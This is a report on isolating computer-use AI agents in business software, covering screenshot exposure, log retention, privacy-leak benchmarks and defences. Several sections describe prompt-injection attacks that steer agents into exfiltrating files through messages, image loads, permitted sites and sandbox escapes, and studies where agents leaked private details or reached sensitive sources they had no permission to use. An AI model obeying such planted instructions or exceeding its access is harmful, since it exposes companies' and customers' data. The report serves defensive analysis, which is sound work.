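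Many business applications show far more than one task needs, which this report calls over-display. Suppose an agent has to check a customer's postcode. The customer's record may also show a date of birth, a credit limit, unpaid bills and a colleague's note about a divorce, and the model receives all of it. Searching for the customer can be worse, because the results may list 20 other people with the same surname. Software companies designed these screens for employees, who often want to see everything at once.

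A fixed list of sensitive fields doesn't solve this because, as Shen and colleagues point out, the same content can be necessary in one task and incidental in another. An agent needs a bank account number to enter an invoice, but not to look up a delivery date.

Microsoft also plans a feature called "local context" that will let its Copilot assistant take into account the files and applications open on the employee's own PC, according to Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows*, a report on the Ignite conference in November 2026. Moving computer-use agents to Cloud PCs doesn't affect what this assistant can see.

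### Forty invoices on four kinds of machine

For example, an agent might copy 40 invoices from a supplier's website into an old accounting program. At 15 screenshots per invoice, it would take 600 screenshots.

| Where the agent works | What appears on screen | Readable files | Open accounts | Can it do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's desktop | The website, the accounting program, and the employee's other windows and notifications | Everything the employee can open | Every site and program the employee is signed in to | Yes |
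| Separate local session | The website and the accounting program | Folders open to all accounts, plus the employee's known folders if she permits it | Only the agent's local Windows account at first | Yes, if the program is available to the agent's account and the agent has the logins |
| Hosted browser in Copilot Studio | The website | The agent's downloads | None at first | No, only the website half |
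| Tenant-joined Cloud PC | The website and the accounting program | Files on the machine, plus any company files its account can open | Microsoft 365, with the account's rights | Yes, if IT staff install the program and connect it to its data |

The hosted browser shows the model the least, but Microsoft does not support custom desktop applications on it, so someone would have to enter the invoices elsewhere.

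If all goes well, the local session and the Cloud PC produce nearly the same 600 images. These still include some information the agent doesn't need, such as other suppliers' balances in the accounting program. The two designs differ more when the agent doesn't know how to proceed. On the Cloud PC, it might open a SharePoint folder to look for a missing order number, and every document it opens there would appear in the next screenshot.

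A "yes" in the last column means only that the machine allows the task. Microsoft says Copilot Studio's computer-use tool succeeds at about 80% of web tasks and about 35% of desktop application tasks, but doesn't describe the tests behind these figures. Failed attempts produce screenshots too, so 600 is probably optimistic for an old accounting program. Microsoft also says the tool is not intended for making financial transactions, which matters if the program pays invoices automatically once the agent has entered them.

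### The path of one screenshot

Suppose the agent runs in Copilot Studio with a Cloud PC, and its ninth screenshot of an invoice shows the supplier's bank details.

1. **The remote machine** captures the screen. Any copy left on the Cloud PC should disappear when Microsoft resets it.
2. **The orchestration service** receives the image and passes it to the model along with the agent's instructions. In Researcher, according to gauravanand, this service also streams the model's reasoning to the user.
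3. **The model** interprets the image and returns the next action. In April 2026, Microsoft let builders choose between OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.
4. **The log store** keeps a copy. Copilot Studio uses Dataverse, Microsoft's database for business applications.
5. **People** may see the image during the run or afterwards. A builder who tests the agent sees a preview of its actions, and anyone who uses it through a chat sees the screenshots in the conversation.

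The model may receive the same image many times. If the software resends all earlier screenshots on every round, as Anthropic's sample code does, and starts a new conversation for each invoice, it sends the first screenshot of each invoice 15 times. For the 600 images, that makes 4,800 transmissions in total, though the repeats don't reveal any new details.

Passwords are an exception. Builders can store login details in Copilot Studio, which enters them when a website or program asks. Microsoft says it encrypts these credentials and never exposes them to the model. The pages behind the login still appear in screenshots.

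The chat in step 5 can also show data to the wrong colleague. Microsoft's Copilot Studio agents use their builder's credentials by default, so a junior clerk who asks a shared agent about one bill may see screenshots of the accounting program as the builder sees it.

The tool can pause and email a chosen reviewer when the model detects a suspicious instruction. But Microsoft says a reviewer who did not start the run probably can't see its activity, and so can't properly judge the request. For a nightly job, a company should test whether its reviewer can open the screenshots.

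Other products send screenshots to different recipients. If a company builds its own application on Windows 365 for Agents, that application replaces Copilot Studio's orchestration service, and the developer chooses the model and the logging. With ChatGPT's cloud browser, OpenAI runs both the browser and the model.

### What Copilot Studio keeps

Copilot Studio can keep logs of each run. A replay shows the screenshots in order, and the log beside it lists each action with its time and screen position, the websites and applications the agent used, and the credentials it signed in with. Microsoft offers three levels of detail for these logs.

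- **All data**, the default, includes the screenshots.
- **Data without screenshots** keeps everything else.
- **Minimal** currently does the same as "Data without screenshots", though Microsoft says this may change.

Copilot Studio keeps these logs for seven days by default. An administrator can set any period up to 33,554,432 minutes (about 64 years), or enter 0 or -1 to keep them forever.

These settings don't affect the agent's transcripts, a separate record of each run that Microsoft says includes screenshots whatever level the administrator chooses. An administrator who selects "Data without screenshots" to keep bank details out of the logs will therefore still find them in the transcripts.

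Transcripts are kept for 30 days by default, according to a Microsoft support article. If this applies to computer-use runs too, the 600 screenshots from 1 December would disappear from the detailed logs on 8 December but stay in the transcripts until the end of the month. Administrators can change this period or stop Copilot Studio from saving transcripts to Dataverse. But in its setup instructions for the detailed logs, Microsoft tells administrators to leave transcript saving on, so a company should test what it loses by turning it off.

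Microsoft's statements on who can open the images don't quite agree. Microsoft says in a slide deck about the tool that only the agent's owner can access the screenshots in its history. But it tells administrators that makers, the people who build agents, can by default view and download transcripts for any agent they can access. The slides may describe an agent that its owner hasn't shared. Administrators can restrict downloads, which is worth doing because Copilot Studio can't delete a downloaded copy after 30 days.

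Deleting everything quickly can make mistakes harder to investigate. If the agent enters €1,900 instead of €190, the company may notice only when the supplier's next statement arrives, and by then a seven-day log is gone. A workable compromise is to keep detailed logs without screenshots for several months, and transcripts with images for 30 days. After that, the text log would still show when the agent entered the invoice and which account it used.

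### OpenAI's model or Anthropic's?

The choice of model affects where the screenshots go. When Microsoft announced computer use in 2025, OpenAI's model was the only one available. Microsoft said at the time that company data stayed "within Microsoft Cloud boundaries" and was not used to train the model.

In September 2025, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025) quoted Microsoft's warning that Anthropic processed customers' data outside Microsoft's environments and audit controls, and that Microsoft's customer agreements did not apply. On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft says its product terms and data protection agreement now cover Anthropic's models in its business services, including Copilot Studio.

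Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted in June that, under the new contract, data still leaves Azure for processing in Anthropic's data centres, mainly in the United States. Topedia's *Reminder* adds that Anthropic's models are outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data in Europe. Choosing OpenAI's model for computer use would not easily have avoided this in April 2026, because the tool worked only in Copilot Studio environments in the United States.

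There doesn't seem to be a published retention period for Copilot Studio screenshots with either model. According to an answer about another product, Foundry, on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, the rules for keeping prompts sent to Claude there are "not explicitly defined", and some data may remain for purposes such as abuse monitoring. IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Copilot and Azure OpenAI* explains that customers have to arrange zero retention for Azure OpenAI through Microsoft's sales staff, and that Copilot works under separate rules. A promise about one product may therefore not apply to another, and a company that promises not to train on data may still keep it.

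Companies should also check each model's label. According to *Anthropic Models in Microsoft Online Services*, a copy of a Microsoft page, the usual terms and data protection agreement do not apply to models labelled "Preview models with Data Retention". Before sending supplier or customer records, companies should get the retention period for the exact product and model in writing.

### How often agents use private details they don't need

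*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents pass on private details that a task doesn't require. Its 246 tasks ran on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. Each task gave the agent an instruction and an invented document, such as a chat between colleagues, that mixed useful information with private details. One agent had to approve a code change after reading a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. It approved the change and mentioned the absence in its public comment.

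The researchers used GPT-4o to check the agents' actions for such leaks. They then repeated the tasks with a longer prompt that explained which details were sensitive and gave worked examples.

| Model | Leaked private details | With the longer prompt | Completed the task | With the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
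| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents companies use now. The pattern of leaks is probably more likely to hold. Without the longer prompt, at least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. An agent that types amounts into an accounting program has few chances to leak anything this way. The risk rises if someone also asks it to write to the supplier about a disputed invoice.

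The paper also claims that models appear more careful about privacy when questioned about it than they are when doing tasks. This holds for GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.89 out of 1 when the researchers asked whether sharing a detail was acceptable, and 0.54 when it did the tasks. But the paper's comparison seems to use task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from its main results, the gap nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, and both Llama models score higher on the tasks than on the questions. Testing an agent on real tasks is still sensible, but the evidence for a general gap is weaker than the paper suggests.

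AgentDAM counts only what the agent writes. The model had already received the entire document in every run, including those without a leak. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the model provider received less data.

A more recent paper, *GapLeak* (2026), examines how agents that lack information they need may turn to more sensitive sources that they can reach but have no permission to use. If an invoice has no order number, for example, the agent might search a mailbox for it. In the paper's tests, telling agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced disclosure, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The tests used manipulated websites, so the results describe an attack rather than ordinary work. Still, an agent can't search a mailbox that its account can't open, whatever its instructions are.

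### Masking, cropping and page text

A masking filter covers private parts of a screenshot before the model receives it. The filter has to run on a machine the company trusts, because asking a remote model what to hide would send it the uncovered image. *MaskClaw* (2026) describes such a filter, which can run on a PC or a company server. For each screenshot, it allows the image, masks parts of it or prompts the user.

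A developer using Windows 365 for Agents could put such a filter in the company's own application, which receives the screenshots before the model does. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft runs the software that receives the screenshots, and the tool's April 2026 settings included no masking step.

Current models are poor at deciding what to mask on a PC, which for a selective filter includes judging whether the task needs each private item. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models correctly judged whether a PC screenshot contained anything private 63.3% of the time. But they got all of these right for only 0.6% of the private items: the text, its location, its type, its risk and whether the task needed it.

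Masks also make the agent less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 970 phone screenshots in which it had to click something. It found the right place in 96.5% of the original images and 70.6% of those with black boxes over private content. An agent that misses three clicks in ten has to look again and retry, which produces more screenshots. A more selective filter should do less damage, since many of the tasks relied on private details.

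The phone filter by Shen and colleagues is more selective, but its prototype treats screens it has no rule for as public and shows them in full. A PC filter with the same default would probably show all of an old accounting program, because few developers would have written a rule for it. In their tests, replacing only names and other text barely reduced the leakage measure, from 0.766 to 0.752. Text replacement might work better on invoices, which contain fewer photos and more text.

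Placeholders are a promising option for task data that the agent has to copy but doesn't need to understand. The software could show the model "ACCOUNT 1" instead of a bank account number, then enter the real number when the model issues a command to type "ACCOUNT 1" into the form. Copilot Studio's stored passwords work similarly. The software would still have to find the number on the screen reliably, and an error could send a payment to the wrong account.

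Cropping is simpler because it doesn't require software to recognise private content. The application can send only the accounting window, or only the form inside it. Cropping doesn't hide private fields inside the form, and the agent may get stuck if an error message appears outside the cropped area. Anthropic's zoom action doesn't replace cropping, because the model normally receives the full screenshot first.

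With structured page text, the model receives the labels and contents of a page's fields instead of a picture. A developer can then write an exact rule, for example to pass on only the invoice number, date and amount. The rule is needed to protect the data, because the complete text of a page can contain as much private information as a screenshot, or more. In AgentDAM, GPT-4o leaked private details about equally often with page text alone and with images added, although those details came from the user's document, not the page. This method suits the supplier's website better than the accounting program, since old desktop software often doesn't label its fields in a form that other programs can read.

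When an application shows the agent more than it needs, the best fix is usually in the application. Many accounting programs let an administrator create a role with a reduced entry screen, which would remove other suppliers' balances from every screenshot without any filter. The supplier may also offer its invoices as a data file. An ordinary script could then read the 40 amounts, and the agent would need screenshots only for the accounting program.

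## How can data still leave an isolated environment?

Data can leave an isolated environment through any channel the agent needs for its work, such as an email, an upload to a supplier's website, or even the address of a web page it opens. This can happen even when the isolation works as intended, because an agent on the right machine, using the right account and a permitted site, can still send data the company never meant to share. Software flaws and configuration mistakes can also let data out.

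### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

With prompt injection, an attacker only has to write "find the price lists and send them here" in a document, and the agent may do it. The theft works only if the agent has all three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out.

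A single tool such as a mailbox can supply all three, because it contains private messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send from it. Willison lists products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the specific route the data took. Those fixes left the models just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions, and vendors can't fix combinations of tools that customers put together themselves.

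Isolating the machine does not necessarily remove any of the three.

| Set-up | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted browser with no logins or connected apps | Only what the user puts in the request | Web pages | Any site it can open |
| Researcher with Work data on | Emails, chats and files | Web pages and incoming email | Any request that the proxy lets through |
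| Invoice agent on a Cloud PC | Accounting records and contracts | Suppliers' invoices and websites | Supplier portals and email |
| Code in an MXC container with no network access | The files that the policy lists | Any file that came from outside | None from the container itself |

The last row is the safest, but the container returns its results to an agent product that may well have internet access.

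Microsoft warns on its support page for agent workspace that prompt injection can lead to data theft. The separate session doesn't prevent this, because the agent opens the malicious document on its own desktop. Under Microsoft's security principles on the same page, agent rights should be granular, specific and time-limited. The preview doesn't fully meet that standard, because "Allow always" covers six folders at once and has no end date.

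### A leak through the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft 365 agent in the Frontier programme, runs in a cloud sandbox with the access rights of the employee who uses it. It asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending emails or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes how files with financial and personal data could leave anyway.

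In the test, a user had uploaded a skill (a file of reusable instructions) that came from the internet. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links for the user's files and put them in a Teams message to the user. Opening the message sent the links to an outside site, and anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in.

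The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the most advanced model in the test. Opus 4.7 exposed more documents than the automatic setting did because it searched more thoroughly.

The weak point was an exception to the approval rule that let Cowork message its own user without asking, presumably because such messages seem harmless. But Teams and Outlook can load images from outside addresses when they display a message, and the requests for those images can carry data. The agent's activity log didn't show the malicious part of the message, so even a careful user would have had trouble noticing it.

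One working demonstration is enough to show that the channel existed, but five trials are too few for a reliable success rate, and PromptArmor sells protection against this kind of attack. PromptArmor presents the finding as a risk of the product's design and reports no response from Microsoft. Willison (2026) discussed the case on 26 May and called preventing such leaks the biggest challenge in designing agent systems.

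### Why an allow list still leaves a way out

Egress control usually relies on an allow list, which checks where a request goes but not who owns the receiving account or whether the data should leave.

The invoice agent's list of permitted sites might contain only the accounting server and two supplier portals. If one portal has a message form, a hidden instruction could lead the agent to paste a competitor's contract prices into it. The firewall would allow this as an ordinary visit to a permitted site. Permitting a file-sharing service is worse, because an attacker can open an account there to receive the data.

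PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported a case of this kind two days after Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The files went to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. Cowork presumably has to contact that service, so blocking it altogether would have stopped Cowork from working.

Data can also leave through a permitted site. In June 2026, the security firm Varonis showed that one click on a prepared link could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive data. This included the one-time codes that people use to log in, according to *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026). Copilot places restrictions on requests to unknown sites, but it trusted Microsoft's own addresses, so the attack used Bing to relay the data. According to a news report that SoylentNews reposted, Microsoft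 had given the flaw its highest severity rating and patched it the week before Varonis published the details.

An agent can also leak data just by opening a web page, since the address can contain it. Copilot Studio's list of permitted websites still lets an agent open other sites. The list would stop the agent from filling in a form on an attacker's site, but might not stop it from opening an address there that contains a customer's name. A company that relies on the list should also have a firewall that blocks connections to unlisted sites.

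Some choices make an allow list much stronger:

- **List exact addresses.** A rule that permits every SharePoint site also permits an attacker's SharePoint site. A rule for the company's own SharePoint address does not.
- **Restrict accounts as well as sites.** Some services let a company block sign-ins to accounts outside its own organisation, which makes it harder to upload files to a stranger's account.
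- **Separate reading from sending.** If the agent only downloads invoices from a portal, it can use a portal account that cannot send messages or upload files.
- **Remove sites after the task.** An address that someone added for a single price list in March is still a way out in December.

Even a good list of allowed sites has to include a supplier's portal if the agent must submit something there, so data can still leave through that portal. The remaining protection is to limit the data the agent can access or check what it sends.

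### How often do the attacks work?

Published success rates for prompt injection range from about 1% to over 80%, sometimes for the same model. The tests measure quite different things.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a Linux desktop on a VM and working copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. The agents had ordinary jobs, such as installing a program with help from a forum post. The researchers planted malicious instructions only where any user of the site could write, for example in a comment or a shared file. These attacks were meant to leak files, damage data or disable services. The researchers made four versions of each combination of nine jobs and 24 attacks, for a total of 864 tests.

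In the first round, an attack counted as a success if it worked in at least one of three runs. Of the attacks, 66.2% succeeded against GPT-4o, 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.6% against Operator. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

In the data theft tests, no agent got a file out through the forum or the file-sharing service. Through the chat service, the success rate was between 3% and 33%, depending on the agent. The thefts mostly failed because the agents lacked the skill to complete them. They tried much more often than they succeeded, and GPT-4o tried in every chat test.

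More capable agents can carry out the whole attack. Liao and colleagues later ran 50 of the most dangerous tests from start to finish, so the agent had to find the planted text by itself. The attack succeeded in 50% of the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% with Claude Opus 4.5. The rate fell to 50% with Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised the attack in 25 tests and followed the planted instructions in the other 25.

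The VM kept the damage away from the researchers' own computers throughout. However, it did not affect whether the agent obeyed the attacker, and the attacker could reach any file inside the VM.

Liao and colleagues chose the 50 tests that had fooled earlier agents most often, so a 50% rate doesn't mean that half of all hidden instructions would work on an ordinary day. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a March 2026 paper on a public competition, instead divides the successful attacks by all the conversations in which people tried one, including the bad attempts. In the computer-use scenarios, the success rate was 3.13% overall, 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

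A success rate of 1.1% per attempt is still a risk, because an attacker can easily send 100 invoices. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 67% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures from a browser test with repeated attack attempts. Attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. The paper also cites OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the user's request was harmless and the attack was somewhere in the agent's environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 73% of the time on that benchmark.

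Attack success rates also vary widely between vendors' models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents that use software tools instead of a screen. In tasks with legal filings and confidential correspondence, indirect attacks succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of an email, which requires no new permission if the agent can already send email. It worked in up to 88.2% of cases with an older model, GPT-5.2.

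| Test | What the rate measures | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 50 high-risk tests | Tests in which the attack succeeded | Claude Opus 4.5: 83%; Claude Opus 4.6: 50% |
| Public competition, March 2026 | Individual attempts, good and bad | Claude Opus 4.5: 1.1%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 16.2% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Scenarios, with repeated attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 49.36%; Sonnet 4.6: 1.29% |
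| DTap, legal tasks with tools | Indirect attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4: 58.1%; Claude Opus 4.6: 9.5% |

Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the first two rows with rates of 83% and 1.1%, so a single percentage from a vendor means little unless you know how it was tested. None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may well do better. But even the best results are above zero, and a company that runs an agent every night gives attackers another chance each time.

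### When the isolation itself fails

Data can also leave the environment because of a flaw in the vendor's software or a configuration mistake. These problems need different remedies from access that somebody deliberately allowed.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Code gets out of a sandbox that should contain it | The vendor's patch |
| Misconfiguration | An allow list contains sites that nobody needs | Reviewing and testing the settings |
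| Permitted access | A supplier's portal accepts messages from the agent | Removing the permission or the private data |

Two flaws in Microsoft's Copilot products became public in the summer of 2026. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026) reports that researchers from the data-security company Rubrik used a flaw, since fixed, to break out of Copilot's sandbox and reach the Azure systems behind it. The researchers presented the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a separate flaw that let code in Cowork's sandbox communicate with outside servers. Microsoft confirmed it had mitigated this flaw on 19 August, eight weeks after PromptArmor reported it.

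Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, an advisory from June 2026, independently supports the first finding. It credits a Rubrik researcher, rates the flaw critical and records no known attacks. It names the underlying Azure service but doesn't mention Copilot. The larger claims about how many customer files were at risk come from Rubrik, which made them in an interview it sponsored, as SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) discloses.

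Configuration mistakes are less dramatic but probably more common. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* examined the lists of outside addresses from which Copilot's pages may load images. The lists differed between Microsoft 365 applications and were often too broad to be a reliable boundary. Some entries contained what looked like the names of individual employees, which suggests that nobody controlled the lists tightly. Since this happened at Microsoft, customers are likely to have similar trouble maintaining their own lists.

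A company can test its own configuration, though it can't find an unknown flaw in Microsoft's sandbox. From the agent's machine, a tester can try to open a site that isn't on the allowed list, reach an internal server that the agent doesn't need, and upload a harmless file to a private account. The tester should repeat these tests after every change to the network or the image, because settings that used to be right may no longer be.

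The agent's account also limits the damage from a flaw. If the account can read only supplier contracts, malicious code that takes over the sandbox gets only those contracts. But if the agent uses a finance manager's account, the same flaw could expose her mailbox.

### Filters that look for attacks

A filter can examine what the agent reads, does or sends. Researcher's classifier proxy, for example, examines outgoing requests. Filters are attractive because they don't require changes to the agent's task or access rights.

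Willison is deeply suspicious of products meant to catch attacks. Vendors often claim a 95% catch rate, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can reword an instruction until one version gets through, and a single success may be enough to copy a whole folder.

Filters did much worse than 95% in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The best version of either detection product found only 30% of the planted instructions. Attacks still succeeded about half the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and against Operator without its safety checks, when the agent's own instructions told it to look out for attacks and stick to the user's request. A model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text still followed them in about half of the tests. These results also come from the researchers' 50 high-risk tests, so the products probably do better against ordinary attacks.

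A filter is still worth having as an extra layer, especially if it also raises an alarm. If it blocks ten requests in one night, the security staff know that somebody is attacking the agent. But a company should not treat the filter as a reason to give an agent access to more data.

### Approval before sending

A person who checks each outgoing message can stop a leak that every automatic control has missed. Operator, for example, had two checks that paused the agent, one for important actions and one for suspected prompt injection. With both checks, attacks succeeded in 10% of the 50 high-risk tests, compared with 42% when the researchers simulated a user who approves everything.

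Approval requests help only if someone reads them, and people get tired of reading them. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) advises companies to prohibit the "Don't ask again" option for actions such as sending email, posting in Teams and deleting files. Users then continue to see the requests, but they may still approve them without thinking.

For an email, the approval window also has to show the actual recipient, the full text, the attachments and the destination of every link or image. Even if Microsoft had required approval, the Cowork leak would have passed a quick check because the recipient was the user and the harmful part of the message was invisible.

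Asking for approval less often, and only for riskier messages, probably works best. The invoice agent could send routine confirmations to known suppliers without asking if ordinary software fills in a fixed template and takes the address from the company's records. Any message with free text, an attachment or a new recipient could wait in a queue until a clerk arrives in the morning. Nobody is available to approve messages during a nightly job at 2 a.m., so an agent that can't wait for an answer should not have permission to send messages that need approval.

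### Keeping untrusted pages away from private data

A company can also avoid the combination by splitting the work between two agents. The first reads suppliers' websites in a hosted browser and has no access to company data, so a website that hijacks it can't use it to steal that data. The second works in the accounting program and never opens an outside page or document.

If the first agent writes a free-text summary for the second, the summary can carry a hidden instruction. It is safer to pass on only a few fixed fields, such as an invoice number, a date and an amount, and have ordinary software reject anything that doesn't match the expected format, such as a sentence in the amount field.

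An attacker can still supply a false value in the correct format, such as a fake bank account number. The software should therefore compare the number with the one already on file and ask a person about any change.

Many tasks don't divide this neatly. An agent that negotiates a delivery date by email has to read the supplier's messages and know the company's schedule. The company can at least limit what the agent sees, for example by giving it the relevant week instead of the whole schedule. PromptArmor recommends similar limits for Copilot Cowork. Administrators can exclude sensitive SharePoint sites from its search, block plugins that write to outside services, and review skills before employees use them.

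Administrators can also block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which would have prevented the agent from obtaining the download links in the Cowork leak. This seriously inconveniences employees, who can then open those files only in a browser, not in the desktop versions of Word or Excel. The restriction makes sense for acquisition plans, but hardly for every team's working documents.

### A planner that never sees the screen

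With all of these defences, a hidden instruction may still reach the model that decides what to do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) redesigned the agent to prevent this by dividing its work between two models.

1. The planner receives only the user's request. It writes a complete program for the task before anyone looks at the screen, with branches for whatever might appear.
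2. Ordinary software runs this program step by step.
3. When a step depends on the screen, the software asks the second model, for example for the position of the "Download" button.
4. If the plan branches, the software asks for a yes-or-no answer to a question that the planner wrote in advance, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?"
5. The software follows the matching branch and carries out the click or the typing.

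An invoice might contain a hidden instruction to email all price lists to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this instruction also chooses the next action. Here, the second model may read the instruction and even be misled by it, but it can't add an email step to the plan. The researchers call this control flow integrity, meaning that outside content can't change which actions the plan contains or the logic that connects them.

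The plans have to cover many possible situations. They averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. If an office program behaves unexpectedly, the agent can be left without a suitable branch.

This makes the agent less useful. The paper reports that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, based on 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently already solved as an ordinary agent. The new design solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. A company that enters invoices can't simply run the job five times and choose the best result, so its success rate would be closer to the first-attempt figure.

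The researchers also found an attack that still works, which they call branch steering. The attacker can't add an action but can make the second model misread the screen. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie banner. If the plan says to close any cookie banner, the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

Foerster and colleagues tried two ways to catch this. One compared the second model's answer with the page's code, and the other had an independent model check it. Some attacks got past each method, and stricter checks also blocked legitimate steps.

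The attacker is still much more restricted than before. They need only one false answer to misdirect a click, but would need several consistent ones to misdirect a payment. If the plan has no step that opens the contracts folder, a fake banner can't make the agent open it. But if the plan has the agent type a bank account number into a form, a false answer about the form's location might lead the agent to enter the number in the wrong form.

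The design could also reduce the data a model provider receives. The planner never needs a screenshot, so a company could use a large commercial model to write the plan and run the second model on its own computers. Users or security staff can inspect the whole plan before it runs, which is easier than approving clicks one at a time.

This is still a research prototype, but a developer can apply much of the same idea to a routine job like the invoices with an ordinary script. Because the steps are the same every night, the script can fix their order, the permitted sites and the fields to fill in, and use the model only to find buttons and read values. A hidden instruction could still cause a wrong value or click, but it could not add a step that opens a mailbox or uploads a file.

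## What does isolation cost, and which design suits which task?

A separate machine adds very little to the bill for a computer-use agent. In the United States, an hour on a Cloud PC costs 40 cents, while the agent's work during that hour can cost about 90 times as much. The bigger drawback of isolation is that it makes the agent less useful, because a clean machine lacks the files, logins and network access that make an employee's PC convenient. Companies often give the agent some of that access back for this reason.

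### Machine time and agent charges

In September 2026, Microsoft listed Windows 365 for Agents at $0.40 per machine per hour in the United States, the same as in the preview. The price was $0.52 in the United Kingdom and most of Europe, and $0.80 in South America, the most expensive region. Keeping a machine always available cost an extra $5 a month in the United States. Microsoft intends always-available machines for interactive work, where someone is waiting, and provisions others on demand for batch jobs.

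Suppose an agent enters 40 invoices in 600 steps of five seconds each. The work takes 50 minutes and costs about 33 cents in machine time.

The actual charge can be higher because Microsoft rounds up. According to Topedia's *A new Pay-as-you-go meter for Windows 365 for Agents*, Microsoft counted each task separately in the preview and rounded it up to the next full hour, so this job would have cost 40 cents. Microsoft's pricing documentation instead describes adding up the time agents spend on tasks within each hourly window before rounding. For a company that starts a fresh session for each of 80 suppliers, rounding every session up to an hour would cost $32 a night. Adding up the time first would cost about $3 if the sessions ran one after another for seven hours.

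Microsoft charges separately for the agent's actions, at five Copilot Credits each in Copilot Studio. A credit costs one cent on pay-as-you-go terms, according to Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide August 2026* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's guide. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, applies the five-credit rate to each step of computer use. On that basis, the 600 steps cost $30, or 75 cents per invoice. Microsoft's list shows no charge when someone with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence uses the agent, but a nightly job runs without such a user, so it probably doesn't qualify.

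Failed attempts cost money too. Microsoft reports a success rate of about 35% for desktop applications. If the agent entered invoices correctly at that rate, and failures took as many steps as successes, each correctly entered invoice would cost about $2.14. A clerk would also have to find and correct the failures.

Licences add to the cost. Marcussen lists Intune and Agent 365 licences among the requirements, and Tech Times' *Microsoft Copilot Shifts to Agent Governance* (2026) prices Agent 365 alone at $15 per user per month. A separate account for the agent can cost much less. Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits to Put Copilot* (2026) reports that an agent's account, mailbox and file storage cost 100 credits, or $1, a month in Autopilot, an agent product that Microsoft began rolling out to Frontier customers in November. At that price, saving money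 is a poor reason to run an agent under an employee's account.

### Copilot Credits and failed checkouts

Copilot Credits are Microsoft's shared billing unit for AI services that charge by usage. *Protect your wallet* (Niiranen, 2026) explains that they grew out of a 2024 scheme for paying for Copilot Studio messages. When Niiranen, an independent adviser, last checked his own tenant, it listed 14 services that could use the credits. Microsoft made Windows 365 for Agents eligible to use them in November 2026.

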